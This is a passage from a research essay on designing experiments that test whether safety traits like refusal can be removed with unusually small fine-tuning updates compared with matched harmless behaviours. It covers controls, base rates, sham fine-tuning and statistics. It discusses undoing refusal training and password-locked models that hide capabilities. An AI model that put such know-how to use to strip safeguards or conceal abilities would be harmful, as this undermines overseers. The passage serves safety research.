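| Declining food questions | $R$ clearly above 1 | $R$ about 1 or lower | About 1 if starting tendencies match |
| Formal replies about food | Clearly above 1 | About 1 or lower | About 1 if starting tendencies match |
| Declining an arbitrary list | Above 1 | May exceed 1 | Above 1, because the list is new |
| Short-answer skill | Above 1 | About 1 if difficulty matches | Above 1 only if the skill is new |
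| Multi-step skill | Above 1 | May exceed 1 | Depends on what the model has practised |

Food refusals and formal replies are the most informative controls. If $R$ is 3 for both, something about harmful content makes the shift compact. If $R$ is about 1 for both and 40 for word problems, difficulty or prior ability explains the 40. The other controls can't answer the question alone, but they show how large $R$ can get without any effect of safety.

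### The nearest existing pairs

Researchers already have some well-matched data. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* uses 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure answers to coding requests, and 7,049 pairs of bad and good medical answers. The answers in each pair have the same subject and format. The datasets of risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice have no matching benign answers.

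However, the controls in these pairs, secure code and good medical advice, are meant to show that fine-tuning by itself doesn't cause misalignment, so they should leave the model's traits roughly unchanged. Calculating gap recovered requires dividing by the change under full fine-tuning, and if that change is close to zero, the control has no meaningful $d_{90}$.

Benign datasets could serve as proper controls if their answers had a harmless habit. For instance, the good medical answers could all use archaic English, with the facts unchanged. The experimenter would adjust the strength of the habit until full fine-tuning on each dataset changed the model's predictions by about the same number of bits per reply. Both datasets would then produce a shift, and $R$ would compare the dimensions of the two shifts.

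*Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* compares a LoRA adapter trained on refusals with others trained on finance and code, using about 4,000 examples for each. The safety adapter overlapped least with the model's original weights and did the least damage to general performance. But the study didn't match the tasks for difficulty, and overlap with the original weights doesn't measure a shift's dimensionality. The dimensionality of a finished adapter isn't a substitute either, because when the paper trained refusal at ranks from 4 to 20, the number of non-negligible singular values in the update always equalled the chosen rank. Ponkshe and colleagues compared safety with maths, but used five times as many maths examples as harmful ones.

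In *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026) give a good example of isolating one ingredient. They trained a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe. Training it with LoRA to write a one-sentence reason after each label raised its accuracy by 4.0 points. The gain could have come from the reason's content or just from the extra training text, so they also tried a content-free sentence of the same length, which did not improve accuracy.

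### Why one pair is not enough

Even a carefully matched pair compares only two behaviours, and harmless behaviours differ among themselves. Nobody has measured enough matched behaviours to know by how much, so we assume that $\log_{10} d_{90}$ has a standard deviation of 0.6 across comparable behaviours, which puts about two-thirds of them within a factor of four of the typical value. If safety made no difference, a randomly chosen safety trait and control would still give $R \ge 3$ about 29% of the time. If the true ratio were 3, they would do so 50% of the time. Observing $R \ge 3$ therefore gives a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, which would raise the probability that the true ratio is 3, rather than 1, from 50% to about 64%.

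So the sample size is the number of behaviours, not the number of prompts or training runs. To detect a difference of $\delta$ in $\log_{10} d_{90}$ with 80% power, in a two-sided test at the 5% level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2}{\delta^2}$$

behaviours. Here $z_{0.975} = 1.96$ and $z_{0.80} = 0.84$ are the usual normal values, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A threefold difference means $\delta = \log_{10} 3 = 0.477$. With $\sigma = 0.6$,

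$$n = \frac{2 \times 0.36 \times 7.85}{0.228} \approx 25.$$

With only five behaviours per group, the experiment could reliably detect nothing smaller than a twelvefold difference.

Poor matching greatly increases the number of behaviours needed. Li and colleagues measured a $d_{90}$ of 4 for balancing a pole, 700 for making a simulated body walk, 6,000 for playing Pong and 9,000 for classifying small photographs. The logarithms of these four numbers have a standard deviation of about 1.5, which would require about 160 behaviours per group. The measurements come from different networks trained from scratch, so $d_{90}$ probably varies less across fine-tuning tasks on one model.

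Good matching reduces the number of pairs needed. If each safety trait has its own control, and the log dimensions of trait and control have a correlation of 0.7, about ten pairs are enough.

The behaviours also have to be reasonably independent. Refusing to write malware and refusing to write hate speech seem to share much of the same mechanism, so they shouldn't count as two safety traits. If every pair of 25 refusal topics had a correlation of 0.8, the 25 topics would count as $25/(1 + 24 \times 0.8)$, or about 1.2 independent traits. A proper sample would need traits as different as refusing harmful requests, flattering users, hiding mistakes and resisting shutdown, and finding 25 of them may be the hardest part of the experiment.

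### Curves and seeds

Because a single $d_{90}$ can hide a difference in slope, the experimenter should measure the gap recovered at perhaps eight update sizes, from ten parameters to a few million, and fit a logistic curve for each behaviour. If the safety trait's midpoint and slope are $m_s$ and $k_s$ and the control's are $m_c$ and $k_c$, the ratio when a share $g$ of the gap is recovered is

$$\log_{10} R_g = (m_c - m_s) + \ln\frac{g}{1-g}\left(\frac{1}{k_c} - \frac{1}{k_s}\right).$$

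At $g = 0.5$ the second term vanishes, so the midpoints alone determine $R$.

Each point on the curve needs several random seeds. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained 80 copies of Qwen2.5 0.5B that differed only in how they reinitialised the last layer. The training data contained 10% multiple-choice questions. Some copies stayed near 0% accuracy because they never learned the answer format, while others reached at least 25%, the score for guessing. The same two clusters appeared in the loss, so a sharp cut-off in the accuracy scoring wasn't the cause. The researchers warn that single runs can be misleading about the smallest model able to learn a task.

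The same could happen with small updates. An average recovery of 50% may mean that every run recovered half the effect, or that half the runs recovered all of it and the rest none. The experimenter should report every run and use the same number of seeds for both behaviours. Taking the best run is especially risky, because the behaviour with more seeds would seem to need fewer dimensions. If a given update size succeeds with one seed in five, the best of three seeds succeeds 49% of the time and the best of ten 89%.

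Extra seeds don't replace extra behaviours. If seeds add a standard deviation of 0.3 to each measurement of $\log_{10} d_{90}$, using five seeds instead of one reduces the required number of behaviours per group from 32 to 27. No number of seeds could bring it below 25. A statistical model can keep the two sources of variation apart:

$$\log_{10} d_{90}(b, s) = a + cS_b + u_b + e_{bs}.$$

As in the earlier regression on prior ability, $S_b$ marks the safety traits and $c$ is the effect of safety. The new terms are $u_b$, the variation between behaviours, and $e_{bs}$, the variation between seeds. With 50 behaviours, eight update sizes and three seeds, the experiment takes 1,200 training runs, and several times that if the experimenter tunes the learning rate at each size.

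### Showing that there is no difference

Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists. Suppose a team tests five safety traits and five controls and gets an average $R$ of 1.2. With $\sigma = 0.6$, the 90% confidence interval runs from about 0.24 to 6.1. The difference isn't statistically significant, but safety traits could still need only about a sixth as many dimensions as their controls.

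To support the generic hypothesis, the team needs an equivalence test. Before collecting data, it chooses a margin, the largest difference it would regard as unimportant. It concludes that the groups are equivalent only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside the margin. If the true ratio is 1, 80% power requires about 28 behaviours per group for a threefold margin in either direction and about 69 for a twofold margin. The generic hypothesis is also consistent with $R$ below 1, so the team needs to check only the upper limit of the interval to rule out a threefold advantage for safety. This requires about 20 behaviours per group.

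Alderete and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning, using 15 seeds for each, and set an equivalence margin of 2 percentage points in advance. Full fine-tuning was ahead by 2.06 points, with a 90% interval from 1.17 to 2.95. The interval included the margin, so the result was inconclusive. The same data would have shown equivalence with a margin of 3 points and ruled it out with a margin of 1 point, so choosing the margin after seeing the data could determine the result.

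They then used the same search to choose each method's learning rate and reran the comparison. LoRA led by 0.37 points, with an interval from 0.00 to 0.75, and the two methods were equivalent. Unequal tuning had produced most of the original gap, and it could distort $R$ in the same way.

### Can matching go too far?

Someone who believes that safety traits are compact might object that matching removes the property under study. Refusal may take few dimensions because it depends on one early decision that covers every harmful topic. If the control also depends on one early decision about a broad topic, matching may have removed the difference that makes refusal a safety trait.

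However, matching these properties doesn't guarantee an $R$ of 1. Two behaviours can each involve a single early decision and still differ in how many dimensions it takes to change them. A model might separate harmful from harmless requests along one strong direction, but need twenty weaker ones to recognise food. The matched experiment could detect this difference, which would be a real advantage for safety.

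The objection does apply to some kinds of matching. If the experimenter chose controls whose gradients were as concentrated as those of refusals, or whose updates had the same stable rank, $R$ might be close to 1 almost by design. Description length is a borderline case, because compactness may itself reduce the number of bits needed to learn a behaviour. It is safer to match properties of the data and the starting model, and to record the other properties without matching them.

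The unmatched comparison is also worth reporting because it shows whether safety traits, as developers currently train them, take fewer dimensions than the other behaviours they train. Someone defending a model may care about this most. The matched comparison shows whether harmful content is the reason. If the unmatched $R$ is 20 and the matched $R$ is 1, safety training is easy to undo, but so is training for any other behaviour of the same form.

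An experimenter could also test the early-decision explanation directly by varying how far into a reply refusal extends. They would train two copies of a model on the same harmful topics, one to refuse in the usual way and the other with a method that suppresses harmful content throughout the reply, such as the staged curriculum. If removing refusal takes many more dimensions in the second copy, the early decision explains much of the compactness. If it takes about the same number, something else must explain the compactness, possibly the harmful content itself.

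## Controlling for how often the model already shows the behaviour

A control can match refusal in length, format and number of decisions but still have a very different base rate, which is the probability that the model shows the behaviour before training. Suppose a damaged chat model refuses one harmful request in five, but writes formally in only one reply in a thousand. Training then has to raise the probability of formal replies from a much lower starting point, and $R$ could be large even if safety made no difference. The experimenter can measure the base rate before any training, unlike excess description length.

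### How far the output has to move

The distance from a base rate $p$ to a target rate $q$ is easiest to express in log-odds:

$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} - \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The unit is the nat, and each nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7. For a target of 95%:

| Base rate | Change needed | Expected attempts to see the behaviour once | Rate after a change of 4.3 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.3 nats | 5 | 95% |
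| 0.1% | 9.9 nats | 1,000 | 7% |
| 1 in a million | 16.8 nats | 1,000,000 | 0.008% |

The last column matters because identical training settings tend to give identical changes in log-odds. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use a standard result about training that maximises a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. The best possible model is

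$$\pi_*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

If the reward is 1 for showing the behaviour and 0 otherwise, this adds $1/\beta$ nats whatever the base rate. A setting that raises one behaviour from 20% to 95% would raise a rarer one only to 7%.

Reinforcement learning has a second problem with rare behaviours, because it can reward only behaviours the model produces. Many methods have the model attempt each prompt several times and reinforce the attempts that beat the group's average. In a group of $N$ independent attempts with success rate $p$, the chance of both a success and a failure is $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$, and the model learns nothing from a group without both. *Knapsack RL* (2025) uses this probability model to work out how many attempts a prompt needs. With eight attempts per group, 83% of groups are useful at a base rate of 20%, but only 0.8% at a base rate of 0.1%.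 *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) reports that four methods learned nothing on a task the starting model never solved, although all four succeeded when its initial success rate was about 20%.

*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by setting the base rate directly. The researchers trained small models from scratch on text puzzles in which a familiar tool, such as a key, sometimes stops working for good. After two failures the best move is to switch tools, and the frequency of this switch in the training games ranged from 1 in 23 such decisions to 1 in 23,000. Each model then made 102,400 attempts during reinforcement learning. At the highest frequency, 21 of 30 runs learned to switch, but none of the 90 runs at 1 in 232 or below did. With four or eight times as many attempts, 15 of 20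 runs at 1 in 232 learned to switch.

An experimenter who gave every adapter the original number of attempts would have wrongly concluded that no adapter was large enough to learn the rare behaviour, when learning it only required more attempts. A fairer comparison would equalise the expected number of groups containing a success, which predicted well whether the behaviour was learned. About 35 such groups gave a 50% chance of learning. That threshold is specific to these puzzles, but with groups of eight it would mean about 340 attempts at a base rate of 20%, 35,000 at 0.1% and 35 million at one in a million.

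A more informative reward can also make up for a low base rate. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on one competition problem that it initially solved 3.9% of the time. Rewarding only correct answers raised this to 10.2%, while giving credit for intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't require the model to produce the behaviour first, because every written example shows it.

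### Why nats are not dimensions

A change of 16.8 nats in the log-odds of refusing may still need only one dimension. If moving the weights in one direction raises the log-odds, moving them four times as far may raise the log-odds about four times as much. When Bhalla and colleagues scaled a single refusal vector up and down, refusals followed a roughly S-shaped curve, as expected if each step added about the same number of nats. The log-odds change therefore measures how much the output has to change, but not how many directions that change requires.

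The base rate can still affect a *measured* dimension, because training can't move the weights arbitrarily far. Suppose the log-odds rise linearly with the weights, with gradient $g$ in a space of $D$ dimensions, and the update has to stay shorter than $\rho$ to avoid damaging the model. A random $d$-dimensional subspace contains on average a share $d/D$ of the gradient's squared length. The largest possible rise is then about $\rho\lVert g\rVert\sqrt{d/D}$, so reaching $\Delta$ takes

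$$d \approx D\left(\frac{\Delta}{\rho\,\lVert g\rVert}\right)^2.$$

In this simple model the dimension grows with the square of the log-odds change. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% would seem to need five times as many dimensions as one that starts at 20%, and one that starts at one in a million would seem to need fifteen times as many. Comparing refusal with these behaviours could therefore give $R = 5$ or $R = 15$ even if safety had no effect.

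Real networks aren't linear, so the square is only a guide. The experimenter can check whether the limit on distance matters by training longer or with a higher learning rate. If the control's dimension then falls towards refusal's, the limit explains part of the difference.

### Estimating small base rates

A simple way to estimate a base rate is to sample many answers and count how many show the behaviour. This estimate is unbiased, but it is imprecise when the behaviour is rare. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that when the true rate is far below $1/n$, $n$ samples almost always give a count of zero. If none of 10,000 answers show the behaviour, we can conclude only that the rate is probably below 0.03%, and even if ten do, the rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

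Small tests can miss behaviour that a model already shows. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues gave five chat models 313 harmful requests. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of them harmfully when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once.

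Angell and colleagues reduced the cost with importance sampling. They steered the model's activations so that the behaviour became more common, sampled answers $x_i$ from the steered model $q$, and gave each one a weight to correct for the steering:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p_{\text{target}}(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i).$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if the answer shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise. This method could estimate rates of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples, and it also worked for sycophancy and hallucination. The estimate is unbiased as long as the steered model can produce every answer the original can. But if steering makes some forms of the behaviour very rare, most runs will miss them and underestimate the rate. The error could also differ between refusal, which has a well-studied steering direction, and a harmless habit, which doesn't.

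A method that takes less compute is to write a reference answer and calculate the probability the model gives it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that this needs only a single pass through the model but misses every other wording. It therefore underestimates how often the model shows the behaviour, especially when the behaviour has many possible wordings. Suppose a model refuses 10% of the time, using one stock sentence in half of those cases, and writes formally 10% of the time in 1,000 equally likely ways. One reference answer for each would give 5% and 0.01%, a difference of more than six nats between behaviours that are equally common. Jones and colleagues also measured the probability of a revealing keyword given the preceding words of the answer. This gives higher figures because it assumes the model has already begun the answer.

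Searching for a prompt that triggers the behaviour doesn't solve the problem either, because finding one failure is different from estimating its probability (*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, 2026).

Whichever method the experimenter uses, the judge's false-positive rate sets a minimum for the measured rate. If a behaviour's true rate is 0.1% and the judge wrongly flags 0.5% of other answers, the measured rate will be about 0.6%, and the log-odds will be too high by about 1.8 nats. Someone should read the flagged answers before using them to match two behaviours.

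### A distribution of base rates

A behaviour's average base rate can hide how much the rate varies across prompts. For example, one behaviour might have a base rate of 10% on every prompt, while another always appears on a tenth of prompts and has a one-in-a-million chance on the rest. Both average 10%. If training adds the same number of nats to the log-odds on every prompt, the first needs 5.1 nats to reach an average of 95% and the second needs 16.7. The second would also be far harder to train with reinforcement learning, because with groups of eight responses, 57% of the first behaviour's groups contain both a success and a failure, compared with about 7 in a million for the second.

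Base rates often vary widely between prompts. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) studied repeated attempts at 128 maths problems and 159 harmful prompts. For most models, many prompts had tiny success rates, so the average success rate improved much more slowly with extra attempts than the rate for any single prompt. Base rates also vary with wording. Angell and colleagues estimated that Qwen2.5 7B gave a harmful answer to one question about spreading xenophobia 0.02% of the time, but 45% of the time for the most harmful of 25 rewordings, a difference of 8.3 nats.

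The experimenter should therefore estimate the log-odds $\ell_i$ for each prompt and compare the two behaviours' whole distributions. A useful summary is the single offset $\Delta$ that would bring the average to the target:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\ell_i+\Delta)}} = 0.95.$$

Prompts with no hits can dominate $\Delta$, so it matters how they are handled. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution in which the share of prompts with rates too low to measure matches the share with no hits. This is better than treating those rates as zero, which would make the log-odds infinite, or dropping the prompts, which would make the behaviour look more common than it is.

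### Matching, creating or varying the base rate

The simplest design is to select behaviours whose base rates already match that of refusal. A team could screen 200 harmless habits in the damaged chat model and keep those whose distributions are closest to refusal's. Some will seem to match only because of sampling error, so the team should re-estimate the base rates from fresh samples before training. Selection does not change the model, but the selected habits may differ from refusal in other ways, such as length.

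A team can instead create the base rate. Clay and colleagues trained several models to produce a film quotation in a fifth of their training examples, or trained them against producing it, and then rewarded the quotation with reinforcement learning. These are the rates for Qwen3 1.7B:

| Preparation | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Trained towards the quotation | 14.0% | 98.7% |
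| None | 0.5% | 10.0% |
| Trained against the quotation | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The task and starting weights were the same in every row, so this is good evidence that the base rate itself changes what reinforcement learning can achieve.

Password-locked models give more control over what the model can still do. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* describes the usual method, which trains a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contains a password and a weak one when it doesn't. In *The Elicitation Game*, Hofstätter, Van Der Weij and colleagues (2025) built such models and a more robust kind trained with circuit-breaking, which disrupts the activations behind a chosen output. On multiple-choice questions, prompting brought out the hidden ability in both kinds, but steering the activations did not. On a coding task, only fine-tuning brought it out of the circuit-broken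 model. Combining methods seemed to help, though Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

A team could adapt the method by training one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests whenever the password is present, and in only 1% of cases otherwise. They could train a second copy to reply formally at the same rates. The copies have to be separate because fine-tuning that unlocks one ability can also unlock others, even those with different passwords.

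The main weakness is that the experiment may end up measuring the lock. Fine-tuning adds the lock, and a small update may remove it whatever behaviour it hides. $R$ would then be close to 1 even if safety traits were unusually compact in ordinary models. In a toy task, models trained from scratch with the lock needed two to four times as much data to unlock as models that acquired it in fine-tuning, so a lock built in from the start is probably a better test.

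The third design varies the base rate of each behaviour across checkpoints and measures its dimension at each one. With $S$ again marking the safety traits, the team can fit

$$\log_{10} d_{90} = a + b\Delta + cS + f S\Delta.$$

If the base rate explains everything, both behaviours lie on the same line, and $c$ and $f$ are zero. If $c$ is negative and $f$ is zero, safety traits lie on a lower, parallel line. If $f$ is negative, the advantage of safety traits grows with the distance the output has to move. The slope $b$ shows how much an unmatched comparison could mislead. For example, if each nat adds 0.1 to $\log_{10} d_{90}$, comparing refusal at a base rate of 20% with a control at 0.1% gives $R$ of about 3.6 even if there is no safety effect.

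Ordinary pretraining checkpoints are a poor choice for this, because almost everything about the model changes between them, and Aghajanyan and colleagues found that $d_{90}$ falls as pretraining goes on. The puzzle experiment had a cleaner method. For each random seed, its training sets contained the same games and differed only in how the scripted player acted. The sets covered a range of about seven nats, enough to estimate a slope. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues trained all the weights, so nobody yet knows what the slope would be with restricted updates. Repeating the experiment that way would take fairly little compute.

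### Sham fine-tuning

"Base rate" can also mean how often a behaviour appears after any fine-tuning, which can be very different from its rate in the untouched model. In the results from Springer and colleagues, training on 100 maths problems raised Qwen3 1.7B's harmfulness rating 80% as much as training on openly harmful data did, while the figure for Llama 3.2 3B was only 8%. A low-dimensional loss of refusal in the Qwen model might therefore have little to do with the harmful examples.

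Medical researchers sometimes test an operation against a sham operation, which includes every step except the one thought to work. A sham for supervised fine-tuning would use neutral prompts and answers but match the actual fine-tuning run in number of examples and tokens, chat format, optimiser, learning rate, number of steps, update size and random subspace. The team would run it at every update size and with every seed.

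The sham's effect depends on who writes the neutral answers. If the starting model writes them, the expected gradient at the start is zero, so the sham shows mainly the effect of random drift. If the person or model that wrote the refusals writes them, the sham also shows the effect of learning an unfamiliar style. Running both would be best. Even a sham can have an effect. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* trained locked models on answers from the weak model they already imitated, and accuracy rose slightly on two of four tasks.

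If $Y(d)$ is the rate of the behaviour after training $d$ parameters, the gap recovered beyond the sham is

$$G_{\text{net}}(d) = \frac{Y(d) - Y_{\text{sham}}(d)}{Y_{\text{full}} - Y_{\text{sham, full}}}.$$

Suppose the refusal rate starts at 5% and reaches 60% with a small update and 95% with full fine-tuning, while the shams reach 30% and 35% respectively. The usual calculation gives a recovery of 61%. Subtracting the sham rates first lowers it to 50%.

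For reinforcement learning, the nearest equivalent is random rewards, but these can still change a model a lot. Clay and colleagues trained an OLMo 3 model with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, and its score on school maths fell from 86% to about 32%. The same kind of training improved a maths-specialised Qwen model. With a broad mix of prompts, OLMo became less capable in general. A sham for reinforcement learning therefore has to use the same prompts and starting model as the real training.

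A sham can't show whether the model has learned to refuse harmful requests or to refuse requests in general. The same problem appeared in the one-example repair at high correction strengths. Testing for blanket refusal requires harmful requests, ordinary requests, and safe requests that sound dangerous, such as asking how to kill a computer process. Bhalla and colleagues used similar prompts and found that ordinary preference training lowered refusals on all three kinds, which suggests that it changed a general tendency to refuse.

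If training only added a constant offset to the log-odds, raising refusals of harmful requests from 5% to 95% would also raise refusals of ordinary requests from 0.1% to about 27%. The experimenter could count an update as sufficient only if it restores refusal of harmful requests and keeps the other two rates within one or two percentage points of the sham. The control needs the same test, because a model that answers everything formally hasn't learned to be formal about food in particular.

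### Why base rate is not the whole story

Matching base rates can miss hidden ability. A password-locked model may do as badly without its password as a model that never learned the task. But on tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the locked ability.

Measuring the base rate of only one behaviour can also be misleading. In one of the puzzle runs, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the rules during reinforcement learning, but its probability of switching tools for that rule still rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other rules had taught it a general habit of switching. Similarly, a model that sometimes refused other kinds of request could learn to refuse a kind it had never refused.

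Sycophancy gives the most direct evidence that a common behaviour can still be hard to shift. Bhalla and colleagues started with a Llama 3.1 8B model that scored high on sycophancy tests after supervised fine-tuning. Training it on a standard preference dataset barely changed those scores. The researchers then subtracted a penalty for sycophancy from the reward. Increasing the penalty brought sycophancy back to roughly its level before preference training, but no lower, and very large penalties reduced the model's general abilities. Going by base rates alone, the shift should have been easy, since reducing a behaviour from 60% to 5%, for example, takes only 3.3 nats.

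They attribute the difficulty to the data, which contained few clearly sycophantic answers outside a small group of physics questions. By contrast, they could easily make the model more playful by rewarding that trait. The two experiments aren't matched, because one reduced a trait and the other increased one, and they were scored differently. Both varied the strength of the reward, not the number of dimensions. The comparison therefore shows that the base rate doesn't determine how far a given dataset will shift a trait, but not whether sycophancy takes more dimensions to shift than playfulness does.

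### What adjustment can miss or remove

If $c$ is clearly negative, safety traits still need fewer dimensions after the team adjusts for base rate, so base rate doesn't explain the whole difference. That would favour the safety-specific hypothesis, but the cause could still be something the team didn't match, such as hidden ability or the breadth of the behaviour. If $c$ is close to zero, the team still needs an equivalence test before concluding that safety makes no difference.

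Errors in measuring the base rate can also create a residual effect. In the example where each nat adds 0.1 to $\log_{10} d_{90}$ and the two groups differ by 5.5 nats, suppose 30% of the variation in measured $\Delta$ within each group is noise. The regression will then estimate a slope of about 0.07 and remove only 70% of the difference. The remaining $R$ would be about 1.5, even though safety had no effect. The team should measure each base rate at least twice, with separate samples, and correct for the noise.

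Adjusting for base rate can also remove a real effect. Developers train chat models to refuse, which raises the base rate of refusal, and a higher base rate may reduce the number of dimensions needed to restore refusal. Suppose safety training makes $R$ equal to 6, with a factor of 3 coming through the base rate and a factor of 2 through other effects of the training. Adjusting for base rate would leave $R = 2$. That is the right value for judging whether refusal is more compact than an equally common behaviour, but it understates the effect of safety training.

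A team interested in both questions should report both ratios. It could also measure refusal and a harmless habit in a pretrained model, then train both with the same method and amount of data. If the team then damages both in the same way and refusal still has the higher base rate, that difference is part of the effect of safety, and adjusting for it would hide the effect.

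## Removing a trait and acquiring a skill on equal budgets

Even when two behaviours have the same base rate, comparing them is misleading if the experimenter removes one and trains in the other. Many arguments that safety is compact make this mistake. They compare the small update that removes a model's refusals with the larger one that teaches it a skill, such as solving arithmetic problems. The first update could be smaller because refusal is a safety behaviour, or because removing a behaviour generally takes a smaller update than adding one.

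### The two-by-two design

Write $d^{\text{in}}$ for the $d_{90}$ of installing a behaviour and $d^{\text{out}}$ for the $d_{90}$ of removing it. The usual comparison is then a product of two ratios:

$$\frac{d^{\text{in}}_{\text{skill}}}{d^{\text{out}}_{\text{trait}}} = \frac{d^{\text{in}}_{\text{skill}}}{d^{\text{out}}_{\text{skill}}} \times \frac{d^{\text{out}}_{\text{skill}}}{d^{\text{out}}_{\text{trait}}}.$$

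The first ratio on the right compares installing the skill with removing it, so it has nothing to do with the trait. Only the second compares the skill with the trait. To separate them, the experimenter has to measure all four costs and calculate a difference in differences:

$$D = \log_{10}\frac{d^{\text{in}}_{\text{trait}}}{d^{\text{out}}_{\text{trait}}} - \log_{10}\frac{d^{\text{in}}_{\text{skill}}}{d^{\text{out}}_{\text{skill}}}.$$

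If removal needs a smaller budget than installation by the same factor for both behaviours, $D$ is 0. If the factor is ten times larger for the trait, $D$ is 1.

The targets for installation and removal should be symmetrical, each requiring 90% of the change that full fine-tuning produces. If full fine-tuning raises a behaviour's rate from 5% to 95%, installation succeeds when the rate rises from 5% to 86%, and removal succeeds when it falls from 95% to 14%. Each change is about 4.8 nats of log-odds.

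These invented values of $d_{90}$ show what the design can distinguish:

| Case | Install trait | Remove trait | Install skill | Remove skill | Usual ratio | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal is cheap for everything | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| Removal is cheap only for the safety trait | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 |
| The safety trait is cheap in both directions | 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 |

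The usual ratio is 100 every time. $D$ equals $\log_{10} R$ for removal minus $\log_{10} R$ for installation. It identifies the case where only the safety trait can be removed on a small budget, but it is also 0 when safety traits are compact in both directions, because $R$ is then the same for removal and installation. The experimenter should therefore report both values of $R$ as well as $D$. Someone who wants to protect a released model will care most about $R$ for removal.

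The model's prior ability can also affect $D$. If the model could already show the trait but had never learned the skill, installing the trait might take 10 parameters and installing the skill 1,000. If removing each took 10, $D$ would be −2 for reasons unrelated to safety. Matching base rates helps, but the model should also already be able to partly perform the skill.

A skill and a safety trait differ in ways unrelated to safety, so the experiment also needs a harmless trait. If the harmless trait is as easy to remove as the safety trait, then a $D$ of 2 reflects a general difference between traits and skills.

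To avoid removing a model's real safety training, the team could run these experiments on stand-ins, such as declining questions about a poison invented for a story, declining questions about food, and converting dates into a slightly altered calendar. The fictional poison keeps the idea of harm but leaves the model with nothing dangerous to reveal. It is a good stand-in only if the model treats it like a real poison, which the team could check by comparing the refusal directions for the two poisons.

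A behaviour installed with an update of rank $r$ can always be removed with another update of rank $r$, whether it is a trait or a skill, because adding $-\Delta W$ to a matrix exactly reverses the addition of $\Delta W$. The same holds for training in a random subspace if the removal run reuses the subspace from installation. To avoid guaranteeing this result by design, the team should install each behaviour with full fine-tuning, start every removal run from the resulting model, and draw a new random subspace for removal.

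$D$ requires fewer behaviours than an unpaired test because it compares the budget needed to remove each behaviour with the budget needed to install the same behaviour. Suppose the log of each budget has a standard deviation of 0.6 across behaviours, as assumed earlier, and the two budgets have a correlation of 0.7. Detecting a threefold difference with 80% power then takes about 15 traits and 15 skills, instead of 25 of each.

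### Skills can be lost cheaply too

We have much less evidence about removing skills than about removing refusals, but one experiment suggests that removing a skill can take very little. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Writing Weights or Training Them?*, trained Qwen3.5 0.8B on two tasks about direction. In one, the model works out whether a landmark is ahead of, behind, left or right of an observer. In the other, called StepGame, it combines a chain of statements to find where one character stands relative to another. They started with a version that another team had edited to stop it repeating itself endlessly.

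They then tested two tasks that they had left out of the training. One asks which of two points on a map is closer to a third. The other asks the same question with the same numbers, but presents them as the prices and weights of products. These are the results for a rank-1 adapter with 676,416 parameters, or 0.09% of the model:

| Task | In training? | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landmark direction | Yes | 28.3 of 128 | 128.0 of 128 |
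| StepGame | Yes | 67.3 of 200 | 197.7 of 200 |
| Map distance | No | 120.3 of 128 | 0–2 of 128 |
| Product distance | No | 118.0 of 128 | 0–2 of 128 |

Two rank-16 adapters caused the same damage. Training took 384 steps of 16 examples each, so about 6,000 examples were enough to teach the model one skill and wipe out its scores on another.

This supports the idea that removing any trait or skill takes few parameters, but it doesn't supply a value for the two-by-two table. Yang and colleagues didn't look for the smallest adapter that would do either job, so 676,416 parameters is only an upper bound for each. The loss of the distance skill was also a side effect, and training aimed at removing it might need far fewer parameters.

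The damage seems to depend on what the training data left out. An adapter trained only on landmark directions answered StepGame questions as if they were about landmarks, and scored 12 out of 200. This problem disappeared when Yang and colleagues trained on both tasks together. They suggest adding a small amount of other data to see whether the distance skill survives too.

### Erased or only suppressed?

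Guessing between the two points would get about 64 of the 128 distance questions right, so a score near zero suggests that the model had stopped attempting the task rather than become bad at it. The outputs fit this explanation. On every map question, all three adapters began the worked solution for StepGame. The rank-16 adapters ended with a direction such as "upper-right" when the question asked for a letter, and the rank-1 adapter usually repeated its last steps until it ran out of tokens.

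The same model had already scored poorly on distance once despite having the skill. Before the edit that stopped it from looping, it scored only 13 and 17 of 128 on the two distance tasks, mostly because it never finished. When Yang and colleagues turned off its thinking mode and asked it to reason in the visible answer, it scored 123.0 and 114.7. They think the adapters probably suppressed the skill too, rather than removing it, but accept that low scores can't settle whether the underlying ability survived. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes fast suppression of behaviour from slow drift in a model's internal representations.

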